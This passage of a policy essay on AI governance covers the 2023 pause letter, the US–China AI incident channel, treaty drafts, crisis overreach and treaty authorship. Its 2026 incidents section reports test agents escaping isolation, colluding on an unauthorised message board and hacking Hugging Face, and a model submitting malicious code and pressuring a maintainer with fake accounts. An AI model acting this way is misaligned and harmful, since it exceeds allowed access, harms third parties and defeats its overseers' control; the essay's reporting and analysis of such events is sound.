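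A minister who agreed with the letter could not have enacted it. Nobody could tell before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter gave no compute threshold to use instead. It also didn't name a legal power or an inspector. Three weeks later the institute published seven recommendations that a government could act on, including outside audits, national AI agencies and controls on access to computing power. Governments adopted weaker versions of several of these.

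The attention helped people working on other texts. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, cited the letter when they called for an international summit and promised rules for very powerful AI. The institute also succeeded in its patient request that the EU cover general-purpose models, but its much more famous request for a pause failed.

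Miotti published fourteen treaty articles with a precise compute cap later that year, and no government sponsored those either, so the lack of a text probably does not explain the failure. A pause would also have been a far greater sacrifice for the leading companies and their governments than anything they accepted in 2023.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Also in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute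 reported in October that no harm had resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public concern rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

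People who knew the Hugging Face attack well drew different lessons from it. On 23 September Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Altman wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's commitments, and later a global alert system.

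Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the same meeting that safeguards had prevented closed American models from helping his team fight off the attack. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny other countries the technology. The incident therefore supported at least two programmes that conflict on whether powerful models should be freely available.

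### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping had begun to discuss AI before the incidents. The US and Chinese governments had already held one round of talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. According to Fudan University (2026), Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing in May 2026 helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the newly announced consultation channels would deliver.

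On 21 July, Reuters reported a planned AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). The Hugging Face attack happened that same month, so it had little time to prompt the plan. Chinese state media and commentators told their audiences that Washington wanted the talks because China was gaining ground in AI, particularly after it formed partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. American commentators instead stressed danger. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

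The incidents are more likely to have influenced the notification channel than the dialogue itself. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. Those meetings took place several days before Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, so the idea cannot have come from their speeches there, though either company may have made the same suggestion privately.

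After the summit ended on 25 September, each government published its own account. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three sentences on AI. The two sides agree to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical except for its vocabulary.

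Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms would be harmless in a hotline agreement, but a treaty that restricted "superintelligence" would need to define the word, because the American government now uses it for systems already on sale.

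Bessent had said the proposed mechanism was for AI incidents related to national security. Neither published text includes that limit or defines an incident. As of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is therefore impossible to tell whether either government would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, in which American agents attacked a company outside China.

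ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the summit fell short of a major breakthrough. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the summit's crisis-management arrangements as an attempt to make relations more stable than personal diplomacy alone could.

### What each side said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models, as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). What the leaders agreed on in Shenzhen is less certain than what they agreed on in September, because most of the information comes from American interviews.

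| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| The channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails, November | Trump: both leaders think at least minimum guardrails are good | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions, November | Bessent: both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Not mentioned, apart from a general call by Xi for human control of AI |

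The Chinese entries for November come from Xinhua's official report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the report, Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI that always stays under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's position, but says "the two sides agreed" on a plan for the wider relationship.

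Trump made his remark about guardrails to NBC. He added that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as opposed. In September Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it was.

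Bessent described the military understanding to CNBC on 20 November in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans must always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may begin without human involvement. The second version would let an autonomous drone choose a target during an operation a general had ordered, while the first might not. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

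The idea had a direct predecessor in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that statement. The 2026 version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but only one government has described it. On the same day, as the review conference in Geneva was ending, American delegates there were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. Accepting a principle in conversation evidently did not change what the United States would put into law.

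Competition continued alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Bills, an investigation and a company's proposal

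Congress had relevant proposals before it when the incidents occurred. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would require developers of advanced models to hold licences. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require companies to put their most advanced models through a government testing programme before releasing them.

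Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic accepted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

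Anthropic's leaked draft is one of the clearest cases of someone offering finished text after an incident. The 2025 Senate bill would require a developer to complete tests before releasing a model, whereas the draft would let the developer release it unless the government won a court case to stop it. A court case takes time, and a model used only inside a company could do harm before any release. Supporters of the draft could answer that officials might misuse the power to ban a product on suspicion.

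The EU could act without a new bill because the Commission gained new powers on 2 August 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. It could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month.

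This is the best example in either episode of preparation helping after an incident, although the timing was luck. The powers, which lawmakers had agreed on in 2023 for models in general, took effect just as a serious case arose. The AI Act may still not apply to the escapes, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests a company runs before releasing a model, and both companies' agents escaped during such tests.

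OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once someone has shown that the safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposed measure of ability is how well a model predicts text, the measure that Kaplan criticised as incomplete.

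In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities. Altman and Brockman published their new proposal three and a half years later, four months after their company's agents had attacked another business. It replaces the yearly cap with a series of checkpoints, much like the safety policies that companies adopted from 2023 onwards. It still has no legal text, list of participants or body to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

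### Did anyone use a treaty draft?

There is no public sign that any government used the drafts by Miotti, MIRI or CIGI. The September texts on AI are three sentences long and take no wording from the drafts. The ideas do overlap, since Miotti's treaty has a hotline and MIRI's list of first steps includes secure channels between senior officials. But Miotti and MIRI both took the hotline from arms control, and diplomats could have done the same without reading either draft.

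Diplomats also had closer models:

- In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation.
- In September 2015, during another state visit by Xi to Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on cybercrime together with a hotline.
- In the 2026 summit's own list of results, the two militaries promised a memorandum on crisis communication.

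The 2015 arrangement is the nearest match because it paired a regular dialogue with an emergency line between the same two countries. If officials reused anything, it was probably their own earlier work, as in 2023.

A notification channel was easier to agree on than limits for several reasons. It required no legislation and no inspectors. It left each government to decide what to report, and it could go ahead while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Above all, it did not threaten the country in the lead. In the earlier invented example of a pause, a state certain to be ahead lost 3 by signing. Suppose instead that a warning channel is worth 1 to each state and costs the leader 0.5 in embarrassing disclosures. If *p* is a state's chance of being ahead, it expects to gain

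1 − 0.5*p*,

which is positive even when *p* is 1. Both states sign whoever leads, so they don't need a veil of uncertainty or a payment.

The channel requires little of governments, which also limits what it can do. A government can stay silent, as Moscow did after Chernobyl despite the guidelines its experts had discussed. It can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two ministries had a direct line. And a government can pass on only what it knows. California and the EU require developers to report serious incidents to them, but neither operates the line between Washington and Beijing.

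The channel is still the most obvious place where a prepared text modelled on the nuclear notification convention would be useful now, because both governments have accepted the principle but published no details.

### Readiness or cost?

Governments may simply have chosen whatever required least of them and then used any convenient wording. That would explain most of these events even if ready drafts played no role. Sorting the international proposals by how much they required of governments and how ready they were helps to compare the two explanations.

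| | Costs the leading AI states little | Costs the leading AI states a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed text available | G7 code: adopted | Miotti's compute cap and the MIRI agreement: no government sponsor |
| No detailed public text | US–China incident channel: agreed | Six-month pause: not adopted |

Governments accepted the two proposals that placed little burden on them and did not accept the two that placed a heavy one, whether or not a draft text already existed. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they don't support the idea that a finished draft makes governments accept burdensome limits.

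Domestic law is a partial exception, because the EU's rules and China's measures are binding and companies pay to comply with them. A light burden at home can still partly explain why governments adopted them. Most of the companies that the EU's strictest duties affect are American, and France fought those duties while its own developer, Mistral, was trying to catch up. China's rules served the government's existing interest in controlling online content. But this reasoning can easily become circular. If observers infer that a measure's burden was light because a government adopted it, no adopted measure could disprove the explanation. A fair test would have to estimate the burden before anyone knew whether governments would adopt the measure.

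Finding an earlier text for every measure is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because researchers, companies and officials had published hundreds of proposals by 2023, and almost any measure would have resembled one of them. A match on a specific detail is stronger evidence. The figure of 10^26 appeared in a research paper in July 2023 and in an executive order in October, and a different number would have served the White House equally well. But the people who wrote the paper and the order belonged to the same small community and may have had a common source.

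Governments are still responding to the 2026 incidents. Five months after ChatGPT's release, they had not yet adopted any of the five 2023 measures, and the only draft written in response was China's. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China had agreed on a channel, and the EU was preparing to use its new powers. Any stricter responses could still be a year away.

Official papers would help distinguish between the explanations. After Chernobyl, the IAEA recorded which guidelines and working drafts the negotiators had. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a similar record for the incident channel, so outsiders can compare the results with the drafts but can't tell which texts, if any, the negotiators had.

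## When crisis rules overreach

Governments have so far answered AI incidents with light measures, such as the US–China alert channel. A deadlier event could lead them to adopt rules that restrict far more than the danger requires and stay in place after the fear has passed. Preparing a text beforehand doesn't prevent this, because that text may itself go too far.

### How haste produces bad rules

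People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can picture it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. Legislators can make the same mistake, and they also have a political reason to overreact. Voters may blame a politician for blocking a measure that could have stopped the next attack, but they seldom notice the harm done by a measure that wasn't needed.

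Haste also removes the steps where someone might catch an error. In October 2001 the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an anti-terrorism bill that both parties had negotiated. House leaders replaced it overnight with a different text, which the House passed the same day.

A crisis can also help pass proposals unrelated to it. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, the legal scholar Roberta Romano (2005) gives the example of a campaign finance bill that had stalled until the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress passed it in 2002, although nobody claimed that Enron's political donations had caused the collapse.

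Emergency measures also tend to outlast the emergency. France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years, and by the time it ended, parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law. Romano points out that Congress took more than sixty years to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, a Depression-era law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Even decades later, people disagree about which crisis laws went too far. Romano considers Glass-Steagall harmful, but in 2016 both main parties' platforms called for bringing back some version of it.

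### The Sarbanes-Oxley dispute

Romano focuses on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. She examines where four of its corporate governance rules came from and what researchers already knew about each.

| Rule | Origin | Research, as Romano read it |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees a company's audit | Reform proposals from the 1980s; stock exchange rules from 1999 | 10 of 16 studies found no benefit from complete independence, and one had inconsistent results |
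| Auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit | Congress considered it in the 1970s; the stock market regulator, the SEC, failed to get a full ban in 2000 | 19 of 25 studies gave no support for a ban, including three that found better audits where auditors also sold other services |
| Companies may not lend money to their executives | An amendment on the Senate floor, adopted without debate | One study, written after the Act, found that loans slightly increased executives' shareholdings |
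| Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the accounts | President Bush's plan of March 2002; an SEC rule for the largest companies that June | Two studies suggested that only some companies' investors benefited |

Romano concluded that most of the rules were "recycled ideas" that their advocates had attached to Enron's failure. Business groups and accountants would normally have challenged the rules, but the scandals had discredited both groups. The share of Americans with high confidence in big business fell from 28% to 20% in a year, and elections were approaching. Republicans dropped their own bill and voted for the Democrats' bill. Legislators overlooked or ignored the available research. In Romano's view, a crisis lets well-placed advocates sell "ready-made solutions" when there is little time to think.

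Her evidence is limited because most of the studies compared companies that had chosen their own practices, and she acknowledges that such comparisons can't establish causes. The loan ban, which she calls a self-evident error, was the only rule that nobody had been promoting beforehand. Both earlier bills would only have made companies disclose such loans. If Romano is right about the research, Congress made mistakes with both old ideas and a new one.

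Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that the Act appeared to have improved corporate governance, but accepted that it was unevenly drafted and that Congress had not vetted it in the usual way. Davis (2015), in *The Institutional Appetite for "Quack Corporate Governance"*, found that large institutions such as pension funds hold more of the companies that score well on internal governance, including board independence, than individual investors do. Davis thinks lawmakers should give weight to what informed investors prefer. However, the finding shows only what these investors buy, not whether forcing every company to adopt the same practices helps anyone.

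Most of the later argument concerned section 404, which requires an outside auditor to check a company's safeguards against error and fraud. This proved expensive, especially for small companies. Regulators delayed the requirement for companies worth less than $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. In 2007 the new audit regulator simplified the checks for other companies. Most respondents to an SEC survey said this had cut their costs by 25% or more a year.

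*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but researchers had trouble showing that the Act was the reason. Coates and Srinivasan also dispute the criticism, by Romano and others, that Congress had taken over company law from the states. Under section 404, for example, a company may keep weak controls as long as it tells investors about them.

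The dispute continues. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (Coates, 2025), a statement to a House subcommittee, cites a 2005 survey in which 83% of finance chiefs at large companies said the Act had raised investors' confidence, but only 33% said it had reduced fraud. Companies had to correct their accounts more often at first, as auditors became stricter, and then less often. Coates was the only one of four witnesses to praise the Act's benefits, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Another witness, Allen (2025), presented evidence that the auditor's check may reduce innovation at young companies.

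Exemptions may also have drawbacks. The congressional watchdog GAO looked at 100 companies that had corrected their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among those exempt from the auditor's check, 73% reported ineffective controls, compared with 59% of the others. The sample was not representative, so this is only weak evidence.

Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore weaker evidence of overreach than Romano's title suggests, but her account of how the rules got into the Act is harder to dismiss. A proposal can survive for years because its supporters are persistent, without anyone showing that it works. Drafters of AI agreements could guard against this by publishing what kind of accident each clause would prevent and what evidence supports the clause. Critics would then have years to object, and officials in a crisis could leave out clauses unrelated to it.

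### A treaty that became an order

The international counterpart began with the Terrorist Financing Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had four at the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 28 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which made much of the convention's content binding on all UN members and gave them 90 days to report what they had done to comply.

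Governments also returned to the treaty, which reached 22 ratifications within months and was due to take effect on 10 April 2002, according to UN News' *New ratification paves way for entry into force of key UN anti-terror treaty* (2002). Nearly every country has since joined.

The Council had never before imposed general, permanent duties of this kind on all states without connecting them to a particular conflict. Stromseth, in *The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Role*, calls the resolution far-reaching. It covers asylum, borders and criminal law as well as money.

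Resolution 1373 also went further than the convention. Hinojosa-Martínez compares the two texts in *A Critical Assessment of the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 1373*. The convention requires states to be able to freeze money used or set aside for terrorist crimes, while the resolution requires them to freeze all the funds of people involved in terrorism, of organisations those people control, and of "associated persons and entities". The resolution also forbids anyone to provide money or financial services to people connected with terrorism, whereas the convention calls for banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments.

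The Council left out some of the convention's most careful parts. The convention defines terrorism mainly as acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. It also guarantees fair treatment to anyone in custody. The resolution contains no definition, and it mentions human rights only in a clause about refugees. Governments had been arguing for years over how to define terrorism in a broader treaty. The convention's definition was usable, but adopting it would have reopened that argument, and the sponsors wanted the resolution to pass quickly.

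Each government could then decide for itself who was a terrorist. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised counter-terrorism laws between 2001 and 2012, many of which defined terrorism broadly enough to cover peaceful dissent. Some of those governments would have passed such laws anyway, but they could now say they were carrying out a UN obligation. In January 2003 the Council told states that their measures must comply with human rights law, and in 2004 it described more precisely which acts it meant by terrorism.

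The case for the resolution is still good. Terrorists can move money to whichever country has the weakest rules, so a treaty that binds only willing states leaves the most important gaps open. Critics say the Council may respond only to specific threats and has no power to legislate. Hinojosa-Martínez replies that the UN Charter does not rule out lawmaking by the Council, that the vote was unanimous and that the General Assembly has repeatedly backed the resolution. He would confine such lawmaking to specific and imminent threats on which nearly all states agree. In practice, the committee that oversees the resolution mostly offered advice and technical help.

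The Council did better in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Its sponsors negotiated for months, dozens of countries spoke in an open debate, and the text defines its main terms. An AI resolution could follow the same procedure. The Council could act only if the United States and China agreed, since both have vetoes, but it could then bind every other country within weeks.

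### Where AI rules could go too far

In an AI crisis, the equivalent of an undefined "terrorist" might be an undefined "dangerous model" or "frontier research". Governments could stretch either term to cover almost anyone who works with computers.

Broad licensing is the mildest of the likely excesses. A licence for training the largest models would affect only a few companies, but the framework proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also require everyone who uses a system in its second risk tier to have a licence. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail and would concentrate power in the organisations still allowed to use the technology. Large companies can also afford compliance staff that a university or startup cannot.

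Surveillance of computing would tend to spread as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls. Scher and colleagues write that if it keeps falling, ordinary home computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those is "certainly not morally desirable". They would restrict research partly so that inspectors never have to monitor everyone's computer.

That choice only shifts the burden. Scher and colleagues hope that restricting research would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within it. Someone would have to decide which papers count as progress towards superintelligence, and a frightened official would probably interpret that broadly.

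Force against countries outside an agreement is the hardest of these measures to correct afterwards. The MIRI draft would allow it on "credible evidence", and the attacker would judge whether the evidence is credible. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq based on intelligence about weapons programmes that turned out to be wrong. Evidence about a secret data centre could easily be worse, since a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whatever the chips are being used for.

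Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse three parts of their plan: gathering AI hardware in central facilities, monitoring training, and tracking researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous because, if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. But the main paper covers these safeguards in a single sentence, while the powers fill much of the draft agreement.

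In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the starting point and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies. They would strengthen defences throughout society instead, and they warn that letting only a few actors control powerful AI creates single points of failure. Scher and colleagues answer that AI might be able to attack infrastructure before anyone has used it to secure that infrastructure, and that some threats, such as biological weapons, may always favour the attacker.

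### How well safeguards have worked

Chatham House wants governments to set up emergency powers over AI in advance, with defined triggers and democratic accountability. It also recommends technical tools such as protocols for shutting down a model. Keeping such powers within their limits depends on safeguards that governments have often tried before.

**Sunset clauses.** President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Officials could write it so fast partly because the Clinton administration had already requested some of its surveillance powers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, though Congress had refused. As a precaution, Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

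One of the other two, section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress kept renewing it while a secret court allowed the government to use it to collect the phone records of most Americans. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, as the section was about to expire again, and let the section lapse in 2020. The expiry dates forced votes, but the votes changed little until people knew how the government was using the section. A sunset clause on AI surveillance would need to require a public report, before each vote, on how officials had used the power.

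**Judicial review.** The British Treasury carried out Resolution 1373 through orders on which Parliament never voted. Under one of them, it froze people's assets on "reasonable suspicion", a low standard that the resolution did not require. The UK Supreme Court struck down that order for this reason in January 2010. Parliament restored the freezes within two weeks through a temporary law, and by the end of the year replaced it with one that set a higher standard for lasting freezes. The court's ruling improved the rule, but it came more than eight years after the resolution.

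Few international bodies offer even that. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson for people on its separate al-Qaeda sanctions list, after the EU's highest court had refused to uphold an asset freeze imposed without a fair hearing. An AI agreement could include such an office from the start, so that a researcher or company could challenge a decision within weeks.

**Narrow triggers.** A narrow trigger restrains a government only if someone else can decide that it has not been met. A week after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised military force against those who had planned, carried out or aided the attacks, and anyone who had harboured them. But Congress let the president determine who qualified, and later presidents relied on the same authorisation to fight Islamic State, which was al-Qaeda's enemy by then.

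Section 404 shows the advantage of applying a rule to large companies first. Regulators learned what the checks cost before small companies had to pay for them, and Congress then permanently exempted the small companies. The staging also gave researchers two groups to compare. An AI law could begin with the few developers that train the largest models and extend to others only after a further vote. The risk is that an exempt developer produces a dangerous model.

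Romano proposed that emergency laws expire after a few years unless Congress renews them after a review of the research. She expected an agency to recommend keeping its own powers, so she suggested that an outside committee conduct the review. The committee overseeing Resolution 1373 reviewed every country, but didn't finish the first round until 2012. It stopped publishing countries' reports in 2007, after some governments became uncomfortable about having their weaknesses exposed.

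Even an honest, public evaluation may not show whether a rule was worthwhile. After ten years and more than 120 studies, researchers could not agree on whether Sarbanes-Oxley was worth its cost, and AI catastrophes are far rarer than accounting scandals, which leaves less evidence to study. A law should therefore state in advance what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Intrusive powers, such as tracking researchers, could lapse by default, while less burdensome ones, such as incident reporting, could continue.

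### Overreach or too little

A rule is excessive only in relation to the danger, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the rule. Take an invented example that measures everything against a catastrophe. Without strict rules, the chance of catastrophe is *p* per cent, and strict rules would halve it. Their ordinary costs are as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe. They also add a 2% chance of lasting authoritarian rule, which is half as bad as the catastrophe. The net gain, in percentage points, is

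0.5*p* − 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5*p* − 2.

Scher and colleagues make their case using a 10% chance of extinction, at which strict rules gain 3 points. The rules break even at 4% and lose 1.5 points at 1%. But Scher and colleagues also claim that their agreement would reduce the chance of authoritarian rule. If it lowers that chance by 2 points instead of raising it, the gain is 0.5*p*, which is positive however small *p* is. The claim about authoritarianism therefore matters as much as the estimate of extinction, and much less research supports it.

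International agreements have more often failed by doing too little than by overreaching. The treaties after Chernobyl did nothing to make reactors safer, and the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement was left unfinished after COVID-19. Romano notes that even in domestic regulation, the stock market crash of October 1987 brought no significant increase in rules. A treaty needs the consent of the states it binds, so reluctant governments usually weaken it.

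Overreach is more likely where someone can act quickly without that consent, such as a president with emergency powers or a Security Council whose permanent members agree. An AI crisis could produce both failures at once, with a weak treaty between the great powers and harsh domestic laws against researchers and small developers who had nothing to do with the accident.

Overreach can also lead governments to do too little later. The cost of section 404 gave opponents of Sarbanes-Oxley an argument against the whole Act, and they were still using it in 2025. An AI law that shut down harmless research could discredit the limits worth keeping. In the first weeks after an accident, governments would do better to start with measures they can undo, such as suspending one type of training for 90 days. They can't easily reverse a strike on another country's data centre or take back what officials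 have learned through surveillance.

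## Who wrote the text, and why that matters

Even an agreement with modest powers can cause lasting resentment if most of the countries it binds did not help write it. Whoever already has a text has an advantage in a crisis, and the texts on frontier AI come from a few small groups in North America and western Europe, most of them in the United States or Britain.

### A small circle of authors

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team wrote the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues thank ten others by name for comments, including MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They used language models for research and some drafting, but people wrote most of the text and reviewed all of it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's global version, describes its writers as "not policymakers" and "not well-versed in international law". Even so, MIRI reports that members of both houses of the US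 Congress had asked it which concrete proposals would help.

Miotti is the only named author of the September 2025 revision of the compute-cap treaty. Akash Wasil, who worked on the draft with Miotti, invited anyone interested to help strengthen it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has three authors. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, Barten thanks six people for their insights. Three of them, Tolga Bilge, Villalobos and Maas, had worked on AI treaties.

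People who run AI companies have also written proposals, and a company's suggestion can evidently reach the top of the UN quickly. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested a body to inform governments about AI safety. Two of its seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, headed AI companies. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders called for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the UN Secretary-General supported the idea soon afterwards.

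There was nothing improper in these people writing a treaty when governments had not, but authors who know each other and share the same worries are likely to leave out the same things. The MIRI agreement covers stopping dangerous training in much more detail than what a country without AI companies would receive. A draft written in Nairobi or Islamabad would probably have started with access to the technology, as African governments started with access to vaccines in the pandemic talks.

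### Judging whether a text is legitimate

An institution is legitimate if it has the right to make rules, which gives others a reason to follow them even when they disagree. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people a decision affects, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly and accountably officials work between participation and results.

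A draft written by experts has almost no input legitimacy, because nobody chose its authors. It can have more throughput legitimacy if its reasoning is public, as with MIRI's published notes, which let anyone see why a clause is there. Its output legitimacy is unknown until governments use the text, so its supporters are asking other people to trust their forecast of how well it will work.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more demanding test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They did not think the consent of states was enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have little real choice. They also thought that worldwide democracy was out of reach. In their view, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states and must meet three conditions:

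- It does not persist in serious injustice.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide.
- Its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures.

Outsiders must also be able to get the information to check this, and to challenge the institution's goals.

The MIRI agreement would do well on the second condition if MIRI is right about superintelligence, but it does badly on consent. A country that refuses to join loses access to AI chips and may face an attack if it tries to build frontier AI, so signing would be weak evidence that it agrees. Other members would also find it hard to challenge the agreement's goals, because only the United States and China could amend it at first. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement stays responsive if fewer countries have to approve a change, and they expect that other powerful states may join the council. The global version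 gives every party a vote on the annexes.

In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, Guerreschi argues that stopping the spread of dangerous AI will require unprecedented global compliance, and that excluding countries the West considers undemocratic makes this harder. A government that had no say in the rules has less reason to search its own territory for hidden chips.

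### Inside the Council of Europe's drafting group

Government negotiations can also be narrow. When the Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in 2024, its then Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, credited an "open and inclusive approach", as quoted by Irish Tech News. Hoxtell's assessment, which the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin published in November 2025, is more critical. It draws on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part.

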